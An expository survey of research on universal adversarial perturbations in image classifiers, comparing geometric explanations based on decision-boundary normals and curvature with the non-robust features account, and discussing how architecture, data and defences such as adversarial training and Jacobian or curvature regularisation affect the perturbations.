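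Most image networks of this period use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a huge number of small cells, so its boundary consists of flat pieces. The Hessian is zero inside every cell and undefined on the creases between cells, so the theorem's condition that uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖ is at least some positive κ is never literally met.

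*The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) replaces curvature with the angle at which two flat pieces meet. If α and α′ are the gradients of the score difference in neighbouring cells, the angle θ satisfies

cos θ = |α·α′| / (‖α‖ ‖α′‖).

Multiplying both gradients by a constant leaves the angle unchanged, so a network can be very sensitive to its input and still have a flat boundary. For two-layer ReLU networks whose first-layer weights are perpendicular, the same paper derives that the boundary bends more sharply where few units are active.

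A boundary made of flat pieces can still curve at larger scales, because the small angles between the pieces can add up. Suppose that pieces of length 1 follow a circle of radius 50, so that neighbouring pieces meet at an angle of about 1.1 degrees. Comparing the gradients at two points 0.1 apart will usually give zero curvature, because both points lie on the same piece, whereas comparing points 10 apart gives about 1/50. Paiton and colleagues report that Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors used finite differences of this kind to avoid the problem, so the size of their curvatures depends on the spacing they chose. Paiton and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in their own networks with a smooth alternative and retrained them, which had little effect on accuracy. The Hessian is then well defined, but it is the Hessian of a slightly different network.

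The theorem still holds in a modified form. Its proof uses the Hessian only to show that x's region lies inside a disc up to distance ρ, and a region with flat sides can also lie inside a disc. For a ReLU network, one would have to check that condition directly by searching for the boundary along many directions, out to the length of the universal perturbation. The same check would also help with smooth networks, because curvature at z describes the boundary only near z, while a universal perturbation for ImageNet ends about 40 times as far from x as z is.

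### Why the full measurements use small images

Fawzi and colleagues call computing all the eigenvalues of the Hessian intractable for large-scale datasets. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072² entries, about 9.4 million. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it has about 23 billion, which take up some 90 gigabytes per image. Computing the eigenvalues then takes almost 120,000 times as long, because the time grows with the cube of the dimension. For ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues estimated only the average curvature, by multiplying the Hessian with random vectors, which does not require storing the matrix. They evaluated it at the image instead of at the boundary. Even on CIFAR-10, the computation required limited Paiton and colleagues to 50 images for a ResNet-50 and 10 for a larger network.

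The amount of computation required does not fully explain the gap, however. Repeated multiplication can also find a few leading eigenvectors, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues constructed a curved subspace for CaffeNet. But the 2017 analysis does not include a fooling rate for random vectors from that subspace, so the 85% fooling rate from one small network remains the main quantitative result.

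Paiton and colleagues also object to how earlier studies projected the Hessian onto the tangent plane. Fawzi and colleagues print the projection as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which is correct only if the gradient has length 1. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* normalises the gradient, but Paiton and colleagues report errors for that formula too when they test it on spheres. For a sphere of radius R in n dimensions, those errors equal exactly 1/(nR), which is the average error if all n − 1 curvatures are right but the calculation also counts the zero eigenvalue along the normal as a curvature. The sphere test therefore gives no reason to doubt curvatures from a properly normalised projection.

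### Distance and shape

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described curvature as the factor that governs a network's robustness to universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli repeated the claim in a 2019 doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*. In a 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, including Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard from the original group, cautioned that ease of attack depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape. For neural networks, they claimed only that curved directions and vulnerable directions seem to be correlated.

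For a universal perturbation v, the relevant distance is from an input x to the decision boundary along v, and boundaries of different shapes can give the same distance. If a flat boundary lies at distance 1 from x and its normal has a component of 0.1 along v, a step of length 10 along v reaches it. The step is also 10 if v is perpendicular to the normal and the boundary, still at distance 1, follows a circle of radius 50.5 with x inside it. The fooling rate for v is therefore the same in both cases.

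The two cases differ under −v, which crosses only the curved boundary, so the LeNet result is stronger evidence for curvature than a high fooling rate for one optimised vector. It does not show that curvature is the main factor. Showing that would require measuring the distance along v for many images and working out how much of the shortening comes from the tilt of the normal, how much from the bend of the nearest boundary, and how much from a different class lying in that direction.

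## Shared directions as evidence for a class

Measurements of normals and curvature locate the directions that images share but don't explain why a network has them. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, proposed that the network uses these directions to classify images. On this view, each direction serves as evidence for or against a class, and a universal perturbation adds a lot of that evidence to every image.

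### Curvature directions for each class

Jetley and colleagues adapted the method of the 2017 analysis and ran it separately for each class c. They used DeepFool to move images that the network assigned to other classes to the boundary between each image's class and c. There they computed the Hessian of the score difference, which is c's score minus the score of the image's own class. The eigenvectors of the average Hessian are directions whose eigenvalues rank them by curvature. To save computation, they left out the projection onto the tangent plane, so their curvature describes the score difference and not strictly the boundary.

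This construction predicts that a long step along a positively curved direction, with either sign, should move images into class c. A step along a negatively curved direction should move them out of c, and a step along a flat one should have no effect. All three predictions held on four combinations of network and dataset. For NiN on CIFAR-10, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, while a second pattern made it assign images of frogs to other classes.

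Jetley and colleagues also compared the new labels under v and −v, which the 2017 LeNet experiment did not do. Along their directions, the network assigns the same class under both signs, as expected from a single curved boundary. They suggest that the symmetry arises because objects of one class can be darker or lighter than the background: a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a network must respond similarly to a pattern and its negative. Networks trained on MNIST can be an exception, because the strokes in MNIST always have the same contrast with the background.

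### Scores that add up

The score curves of individual images are more informative than the averages. As an image moves along one of these directions d, the score of class c follows nearly the same curve whichever image it is, only shifted up or down. Jetley and colleagues write this as

f_c(x) ≈ G(t) + H(x⊥)

where t is the component of x along d and x⊥ is the rest of the image. Adding a step s along d changes the score by G(t + s) − G(t), which does not depend on x⊥. For example, if G(t) = t²/200 and t lies between −5 and 5 for most images, a step of 100 raises the score of class c by between 45 and 55 for all of them.

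If shared directions act as evidence for a class, that would explain the dominant classes in the 2016 experiments. Adding a vector with a large component along a direction of class c raises c's score for every image, so the network can predict c whatever its original prediction was. Jetley and colleagues inferred this from the score curves and did not test it separately on the 2016 vectors.

Correlated decision boundaries explain universal perturbations better than a shared nearest class does. Paiton and colleagues found that the classes closest to a CIFAR-10 image are more closely related to the image's content in an ordinary network than in one trained to resist attacks. If the nearest class depends on what the image shows, it is unlikely to be the same for most images.

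### Accuracy and attacks in the same subspace

To test whether the network needs these directions, Jetley and colleagues projected images onto subspaces and measured the remaining accuracy. They built each subspace from a fixed number of directions per class, using the most positively curved, the most negatively curved, both together, or the flattest. In many cases, a fairly small number of curved directions of either sign preserved most of the accuracy, while the flattest directions preserved little. Training and test accuracy rose together over the most curved directions and separated only over the flatter ones, so the network's reliance on the curved directions is not overfitting.

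They then took various attacks, including DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the 2016 universal perturbations, and measured how much of each attack's length lay in the same subspaces. The attacks were concentrated in the subspaces that preserved accuracy. For universal perturbations, this is close to the measurement missing from the 2016 paper, although the subspaces consist of curved directions instead of normals.

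Accuracy might survive simply because the curved directions contain most of the image, although measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest otherwise. Their shared curved directions held less of the difference between two images than of random noise, but they chose those directions differently. A better control would project the images onto the directions in which photographs vary most.

### First-order information gives the same ranking

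Jetley and colleagues next repeated the projection test with a ranking that did not use curvature. They collected the DeepFool perturbations of many images in a matrix and ranked its singular vectors by singular value. Accuracy depended on this ranking in much the same way as on the ranking by curvature. The method also needed little enough computation to use on ImageNet networks, once they had reduced the perturbations to 100 or 120 pixels a side to save memory.

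This weakens the claim that curvature is the governing factor, because first derivatives are enough to find the directions that matter. A simple model shows how the two rankings can agree. Suppose the score difference is

F(x) = ½(κ_1 t_1² + κ_2 t_2² + …)

where t_j is the component of x along direction j. The slope along direction j is κ_j t_j, so a strongly curved direction is also a steep one for any image with a sizeable component along it. The slope has opposite signs for positive and negative t_j, but singular values ignore sign. If the components of the images vary independently and by equal amounts, the singular values rank the directions by the size of κ_j. In this model, the falling singular values of 2016 and the curved subspace of 2017 are two measurements of the same structure.

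Curvature is still needed to explain why v and −v lead to the same class. Random vectors from LeNet's curved subspace also fooled more images than vectors from its normal subspace. Paiton and colleagues found the same association by searching for directions in which the boundary was closest to an image, where it was more sharply curved than in random subspaces. This confirms that steep and curved directions overlap, but it does not establish which property makes a network vulnerable.

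### Removing directions by shrinking the image

If a network classifies with its vulnerable directions, removing them should also lower its accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet with 2,000 ImageNet images. They computed a DeepFool perturbation for each image, shrank the perturbed image, and enlarged it to the network's input size of 227 by 227 pixels. They did not retrain the network. The last three columns give the fooling rate for perturbations at their original length, twice that length, and ten times that length.

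| Pixels a side after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Original length | Doubled | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 95.65% |
| 120 | 51.75% | 36.15% | 49.80% | 92.90% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images to 100 pixels lowered accuracy by nearly ten percentage points and cut the fooling rate to 41.65%. Making the perturbations ten times as long raised the fooling rate back to 88.30%, though their norm was still only about 1.5% of the image's. Random noise more than five times that long changes about 10% of the labels on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, so length alone does not explain the recovery. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can do even better. When Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to the directions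 that survive shrinking, it was as effective as before.

The reported norms also suggest that vulnerability and accuracy overlap only partly. At 100 pixels, the images kept 97% of their norm, while the perturbations kept only 59%. The attack therefore relied heavily on fine detail, but most of the network's accuracy did not. The test used a separate perturbation for each image, so it is evidence about universal perturbations only to the extent that the two kinds of attack share directions.

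### Perturbations that dominate the image

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues studied class scores without measuring the boundary. They gave VGG-19 a clean image, a perturbation alone, and the sum of the two, then compared the resulting lists of 1,000 scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

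They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of photographs, adding the two photographs in each pair together. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of these cases, that photograph's scores correlated more strongly with the sum's scores than the other photograph's did.

Zhang and colleagues built a universal perturbation that sends images to the class "sea lion". The network's scores for the perturbed image correlated more with its scores for the perturbation alone than with its scores for the clean image, where the correlation was close to 0. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 grey levels, well above the perturbation's limit of 10, left a correlation of 0.91 with the clean image's scores. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the scores, though less strongly. Perturbations computed for one image did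 not, and their own scores correlated only weakly with those of the perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains its own features and that the image acts as background noise to them. Their main comparison uses one image and one target class, with more examples in a supplement.

The correlation fits both this conclusion and the geometric account. If scores add up as Jetley and colleagues found, the scores of the sum will resemble those of whichever input has the larger scores, so a long step along a class direction would dominate the image in the same way. The perturbation also has a similar effect with no image present, which is more informative because it means the effect depends little on the boundary near any particular photograph.

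Zhang and colleagues tested this further by building perturbations from unrelated photographs. For eight target classes, they compared ImageNet with two collections of photographs of objects and one of scenes. Perturbations built from ImageNet made VGG-16 classify 75.0% of ImageNet test images as the target class, and those built from the other collections did so for 73.4% to 75.1%. Across all five networks, replacing ImageNet with another collection lowered this rate by at most about seven percentage points. Plain white images and random noise were poorer substitutes, so the images used to build a perturbation need some of the structure of photographs.

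On GoogLeNet, scene photographs gave a rate of 76.4%, counting any wrong label, whereas Mopuri and Garg had reached 28.2% with the 2016 algorithm. The earlier results therefore depended on the kind of photograph mostly because of a limitation of that algorithm.

Transfer between networks is harder for the feature account to explain. The "sea lion" perturbations fooled networks of a different design on 35% to 60% of images, but those networks labeled at most 1.6% of them "sea lion". The target label transferred appreciably only between VGG-16 and VGG-19, at 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. If the perturbations contained features that any network learns from photographs of sea lions, the other networks should have assigned the same label. Much of the link between a perturbation and a class seems to be specific to the particular network.

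### Non-robust features

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a shorter version of the same work, extends a broader theory from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). According to that theory, adversarial examples exist because the data contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse.

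Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary can change each input within a fixed limit. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

The linear classifier from the first section is an example if its boundary passes through the origin. The feature f(x) = n·x, where n is the shared unit normal, has y·f(x) = 1 for every input. An adversary with a limit of ε can lower this to 1 − ε, so the feature is non-robust once ε reaches 1. Its gradient is n, so in this case the shared normal and the non-robust feature correspond to the same direction.

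To show that such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. They picked a random target class for each image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict the target, and labelled the image with the target. A new network trained on this set had 63.3% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images and 87.9% on a nine-class version of ImageNet. Only the perturbations linked the images to their labels, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help a network recognise real members of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues regard the directions that Jetley and colleagues describe as further examples of non-robust features.

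Those perturbations were specific to each image. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with universal ones in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. The table gives the accuracy on normal test images after training on the relabelled sets. All three tasks have ten classes, so guessing would give 10%.

| Training images and norm | Perturbations for single images | Universal perturbations |
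|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, l2 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, l-infinity | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations therefore carry some usable class information, but much less than perturbations for single images. Some of the 26.5% accuracy could come from ordinary visible features that the perturbation slightly strengthens. To test this, Park and colleagues chose the target class by a fixed rule, so the visible content of each image pointed to a wrong class. Accuracy fell to 19.1%, which is still above chance.

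The signal weakened as each perturbation was built from more images, with accuracy falling from 74.5% for a single image to 34.3% for 16 images and 19.1% for 256. Sharing a limited norm among several images does not explain the decline, because halving the norm of a single-image perturbation did not reduce accuracy.

The low scores may understate the class information. With universal perturbations, a network can fit the training labels by spotting a few recurring patterns, without learning anything it can use on normal photographs. Park and colleagues found that adding more distinct perturbations helped only marginally, but this is a weak control because their perturbations for any one class looked much alike.

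The perturbations' appearance supports the opposite conclusion. When enlarged, they show faint bird heads or outlines of cars, and the patches that most resemble the target class have the strongest effect. They also keep some of their effect when shifted, whereas the effect of perturbations for single images falls to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Park and colleagues doubt that the small inner products in the 2016 paper indicate real diversity, because separate runs gave similar patterns in different positions. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that a non-robust feature could look like this if it responds to a small but predictive part of a visible feature, such as a dog's nose.

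However, non-robust features may not explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. If only one network labels a vector "sea lion", such blind spots may cause part of the vector's effect.

### Whether the two accounts compete

Zhang and colleagues present their explanation as an alternative to the geometric one because it does not rely on properties of the boundary. The best evidence for treating it as an alternative is that their method uses no curvature, works with unrelated photographs, and produces patterns that resemble the target class. The theorems about normals and curvature predict none of this and do not explain the dominant classes.

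But the feature account does not predict how long a universal perturbation has to be, or explain why a random vector from LeNet's curved subspace fools the network on about 85% of images. The geometric account is strongest on these points. The weak signal that Park and colleagues measured also counts against the strong claim that universal perturbations consist of class features found in the data. Tsuzuku and Sato's striped perturbations fooled networks on up to half of all images, although their method searched only for sensitive frequencies.

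The accounts mostly answer different questions. The geometric account describes the conditions under which one vector works on many inputs, and the feature account offers a reason why training creates those conditions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that connects them. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster has one of two labels. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, trained by an idealised form of gradient descent until the loss is small.

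Let u be the sum of the cluster centres, with a plus sign for one label and a minus sign for the other. By the theorem, a step along −u or u, depending on the input's label, changes the network's answer on nearly all new inputs. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, a step of length at most a constant times √(d/k) is enough. This makes u a universal direction in the terms used here. It depends only on the data, so the same vector works on every network this training can produce.

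A linear score shows where the perturbation's length comes from. With 100 exactly perpendicular clusters of negligible spread in 10,000 dimensions, the score u·x/d is +1 or −1 at every cluster centre. Its gradient has length √(k/d) = 0.1, so a step of length 10 reaches the boundary, while the centres have length 100. The step is short because the score responds to all 100 cluster directions at every input, although only one is relevant to any given input. Frei and colleagues prove that trained ReLU networks have the same fault, despite being nonlinear. In this setting, the boundary has a shared direction because the network adds up evidence for all clusters at every input.

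The theorem covers two classes and shallow networks, so it does not show that deep image networks work this way. A possible counterpart in deep networks is neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around the class average. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) cites neural collapse as the reason the method of Ye and colleagues can fool a network on so many images with one vector.

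### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Jetley and colleagues concluded that suppressing a network's response to its vulnerable directions must reduce its accuracy. The AlexNet test supports this conclusion for a network that is otherwise unchanged. They did not rule out a network that is both accurate and robust, but they expected that it would have to use features in a more complicated way.

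Later theory confirms that such networks can exist. For the clustered data above, Frei and colleagues construct an accurate network with one hidden unit per cluster, each responding only to inputs from its cluster. In the example with 100 clusters, changing this network's classification takes a step of about 50 instead of 10, but ordinary training does not find this network. Ilyas and colleagues show that, in one model with two Gaussian classes, robust training leads away from the most accurate classifier. In another model, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

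In practice, the networks these groups trained to be robust were less accurate on clean images. The usual method is adversarial training, which computes new perturbations throughout training and teaches the network to label the perturbed images correctly. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.25% to 90.83% and raised accuracy under attacks of norm 0.5 from 0% to 70.90%. With a different network and a norm of 1.0, Park and colleagues measured a larger drop in clean accuracy, from 94.8% to 80.0%.

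These figures are for protection against perturbations computed separately for each image, which is more protection than a universal perturbation requires. On ten-class ImageNet, adversarial training with a norm of 6 lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 86.7%. A universal perturbation built for an ordinary network had no effect on the adversarially trained network, however much Park and colleagues enlarged the perturbation. One built for the adversarially trained network did have an effect, with a norm of 30.

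## How architecture, data and training change the shared directions

If correlated decision boundaries cause universal perturbations, weakening the correlation should make the perturbations less effective. Training methods that make networks robust offer a way to test this, but they usually also move the boundary farther from each image. This lowers the fooling rate at a fixed norm even if the boundary keeps its shape and orientation. If every distance doubled and nothing else changed, a universal perturbation would have to be twice as long to achieve the same fooling rate.

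Dividing the length of a universal perturbation by that of a typical minimal perturbation corrects for differences in distance to the decision boundary. In the 2016 ImageNet experiments, this ratio was about 40, compared with about 390 for a random vector. An intervention that only moves the boundary farther away leaves the ratio at about 40, while one that removes the correlation between boundaries should raise it towards 390.

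### A standard and an adversarially trained network

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison of standard and adversarial training in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST to 99.3% accuracy and computed a perturbation for each test image with the fast gradient sign method. They then drew random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors of these perturbations. The l-infinity limit in their MNIST experiments was 0.3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. On test images not used to compute the singular vectors, the random vectors had an average fooling rate of 36%. On an adversarially trained network, vectors drawn in the same way had a fooling rate of only 1.7%.

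Greater distance to the boundary could produce this fall by itself. If the boundaries are flat, all images are equally far from them, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction within the five-dimensional space, then moving the boundaries about 4.5 times as far away lowers the fooling rate from 36% to 1.7% without any change in the normals.

The distance probably grew. Gupta and colleagues report that random noise fools ordinary networks 8% to 10% of the time, though they don't break this down by dataset. If adversarial training had removed only the shared directions, vectors from the five-dimensional space should still have fooled the network about that often. Park and colleagues' result for ten-class ImageNet also fits a greater distance. They could still build a universal perturbation for an adversarially trained network, but they used a norm of 30.

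The singular values are better evidence that the correlation itself fell. They decreased more slowly for the adversarially trained network, and distance cannot explain this because every gradient-sign perturbation has the same length. However, these perturbations are not normals, because taking signs gives a pixel with a negligible derivative the same weight as the pixel with the largest. If the adversarially trained network's gradients are concentrated in a few pixels, noise in the remaining signs could make the gradients look less related than they are.

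Gupta and colleagues also fitted a hyperplane to the boundary between each pair of classes, using boundary points near many images. In the standard network, 38 of 81 boundaries fitted a hyperplane closely, with a predicted R² (a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match) of at least 0.9, compared with none in the adversarially trained network. A close fit means the boundary faces the same way near all the images used, so this result also suggests that adversarial training reduces the correlation.

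It is unclear how far these results extend beyond MNIST, because the MNIST network is unusually close to linear. Gupta and colleagues removed the activation functions from a copy of the network and used its weights, without any images, to compute one fixed perturbation for each class. These perturbations fooled the original network on 87% of MNIST images. The same method fooled VGG-16 on only 46% of images, while perturbations computed from VGG-16's gradient at each image fooled it on 96%.

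### Penalising curvature

Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, tried to isolate one of them. They first found that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of its training loss ℓ around test images. They then trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial examples, by adding a multiple of

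‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the loss. Here z is a unit vector along the signs of the gradient and h is a small step. If the loss is linear near x, its gradient does not change over the step and the penalty is zero.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes of fine-tuning with this penalty. The attack computes a separate perturbation for each image in 20 gradient steps, with an l-infinity limit of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

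| Network and test images | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The penalty therefore provides most of the robustness that adversarial training does. A gradient-free attack was no more successful against the WideResNet, so the penalty is probably not just hiding the gradients from the attacker.

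This still does not test the 2017 curvature theorem. Each attack was computed for a single image, so the results include no fooling rate for a universal perturbation. The penalty also acts along the gradient, which is roughly normal to the boundary, whereas the shared curved directions in the 2017 experiments are tangent to it. An estimate over random directions confirmed that curvature fell more widely during fine-tuning, but these measurements do not show whether images still shared curved directions.

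Lower curvature also changes the distance to the boundary, by the study's own theorem. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, g the length of the gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the minimal perturbation has length at least

(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, this is close to 1 when ν is very small and 0.5 when ν = 4. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the normalised inner product between the two directions averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. So a fall in the fooling rate after curvature regularisation could come from greater distance, the loss of shared curvature, or both.

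The lower curvature is consistent with the poor hyperplane fits of Gupta and colleagues, because a boundary can be nearly flat near every image and still be oriented differently from one image to the next. The curvature measurements cover a small neighbourhood of each image, whereas the hyperplane fits compare boundary points near different images.

### Penalising the Jacobian

Jacobian regularisation penalises first derivatives instead of second derivatives. It adds a multiple of the sum of the squared entries of J(x) to the training loss. Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) reports that this made networks up to four times as robust to universal perturbations while maintaining accuracy on clean images. The experiments used LeNet on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST,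 a set of small pictures of clothing.

The theoretical case for the method is an upper bound based on the norms of the Jacobians. To first order, a vector v changes the scores of image x_i by J(x_i)v. If the Jacobians of n images are stacked into one matrix with largest singular value σ, then

Σ‖J(x_i)v‖² ≤ σ²‖v‖² ≤ ‖v‖² Σ‖J(x_i)‖²,

where the norm of a Jacobian is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Only σ depends on whether the images share directions. For example, if each Jacobian is a single row of length 1, σ² is n when all the rows are identical and 1 when they are mutually perpendicular. The sum on the right is n in both cases. Shrinking every Jacobian lowers this sum without making the images' sensitive directions any less alike.

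The cosine similarity between the Jacobians of different images would separate the two effects, because it doesn't change when every Jacobian shrinks by the same factor. In a simple model, each Jacobian is the sum of a part common to all images and an individual part, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If the cosine fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio of the common part's squared length to the individual part's squared length would fall by a factor of four.

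The penalty also makes scores change more slowly with the input, so the gain in robustness does not by itself show that the correlation fell. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* describes the same kind of penalty as a way to increase classification margins. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reports that it also protects against attacks computed separately for each image, as expected if the boundary moves farther from the images. Comparing networks with equal median distances to the boundary but different cosines could isolate the effect of correlation.

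### Training against one shared vector

*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes a defence aimed directly at universal perturbations. It looks for network weights w that minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σ ℓ_w(x_i + δ),

the average loss under the most harmful single vector δ. Training alternates between changing δ to raise the loss and changing w to lower it. The 2016 retraining experiment, by contrast, used a fixed set of ten vectors in each round.

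Ordinary adversarial training takes the maximum over perturbations separately for each image, which is a stricter requirement than resisting a single perturbation shared by all images. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from its own flat piece of boundary and all the normals are perpendicular to one another. An attacker who can choose a different vector of norm 2 for each image can fool the network on all of them, but a single vector of norm 2 can fool it on at most four, because fooling it on n images takes a norm of at least √n.

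Of the objectives discussed here, this one comes closest to targeting the correlation. A network can satisfy it by making its normals less alike, even if the boundary stays just as close to each image. But the network can also satisfy it by moving the boundary farther from the images, so determining which change took place again requires measuring the normals and distances before and after training, not just accuracy under a universal attack.

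### How convolution favours certain waves

Architecture, as well as training, can produce shared directions. Tsuzuku and Sato derived the effect of their striped perturbations, which are single waves, from the way convolution works. A convolution adds up shifted copies of an image, each multiplied by one of the filter's weights. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so if the filter wraps around at the edges of the image, the sum is another wave of the same frequency. The filter scales each frequency by a fixed factor, whatever image the wave is added to. For instance, a filter that averages each pair of neighbouring pixels leaves a uniform pattern unchanged and cancels one that alternates between +1 and −1.

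In a stack of single-channel convolutions without activation functions, each layer scales each frequency by a factor, and these factors multiply across layers. If each of 16 layers amplifies one frequency 20% more than another, the whole stack amplifies it about 18 times as much. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that, with several channels, the input direction to which such a linear network is most sensitive can still be a single wave. The result also holds with normalisation layers or a skip connection. Average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging blocks of pixels, combines a few frequencies. The proofs do not cover ReLUs or max pooling, so the evidence for real networks is experimental.

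Under an l-infinity limit of 20, Tsuzuku and Sato used a single wave to fool four ImageNet networks on 62% to 76% of images, compared with 15% to 20% for random noise. This suggests that similar designs can share sensitive directions. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10 and the best wave for each network, the rates were 51% to 82%, compared with 5% to 8% for noise. Changing a single pixel by the full brightness range almost never fooled the networks.

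The 2016 universal perturbations seem to exploit the same sensitivity. Tsuzuku and Sato plotted the frequencies of these perturbations and found most of the strength in the low and middle range, where single waves are also effective.

Convolution alone does not make a network sensitive to these waves. On MNIST, the best wave fooled three of four convolutional networks on less than 0.5% of images, even with a limit of 30. It fooled the fourth on 90%, but random noise fooled that network on 56%. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that MNIST is so uniform and easy that networks learn to respond to the digits themselves. If so, the training data help determine whether a network is sensitive to these waves.

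### Preferred directions before training

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how a network's design affects the directions it can learn. They generated noisy images of 32 by 32 pixels, adding a fixed pattern v for one class and subtracting it for the other. A linear classifier can solve this task equally well for any v. Modern convolutional networks fitted the 10,000 training images almost perfectly, but when v was a wave, their accuracy on new images depended heavily on the wave's frequency. Logistic regression was more accurate than these networks at many frequencies.

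Pooling was a major cause of the differences in accuracy between frequencies, since accuracy became similar across them once pooling was removed. Pooling keeps only some of the positions in an image, so several input frequencies merge into one output frequency. If the filter before pooling weakens the frequency that carries the class information, noise from a stronger frequency hides the signal. For example, a filter might pass the first of two merging frequencies at full strength and the second at a tenth. With signal and noise of equal size, the paper's formula gives a best possible accuracy of almost 100% if the class information is at the first frequency and about 54% if it is at the second.

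Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found an architecture's preferred directions without training it by averaging the matrix ∇f∇fᵀ over many random initialisations, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the image. The preferred directions are the leading eigenvectors of this average. The method resembles the 2016 singular-value test, but averages over untrained networks instead of images. The eigenvalues fell especially fast for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

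Such a fall implies that gradients are related before any training, so some of the correlation between normals in a trained network could come from its architecture alone. The preferred directions differ between architectures, which would also help explain why universal perturbations transfer best between similar networks. But these experiments measured accuracy and did not test universal perturbations, so they do not show whether removing pooling would make a network harder to fool with a single perturbation.

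### Boundaries follow the data

The data also influence where boundaries form. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from an image to the boundary within chosen groups of directions. For a fully connected network on a synthetic task with 100 dimensions, only one of which was informative, the median distance was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it.

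For photographs, researchers grouped directions by frequency. The decision boundaries of ImageNet networks were close to the images in low-frequency directions and far from them in high-frequency directions. To see whether the data or the architecture caused this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks with the same architecture. The pattern of distances largely reversed, though not exactly, and the same happened on MNIST. The data must therefore determine much of the pattern.

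Removing information from the training images has a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks had nearby boundaries across the whole frequency range. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on images without high frequencies, it became almost insensitive to those frequencies, and its accuracy on the original images was about three percentage points lower. Continuing to train an ordinary network on the filtered images had the same result. Changing the training data can therefore remove a whole set of sensitive directions for all images.

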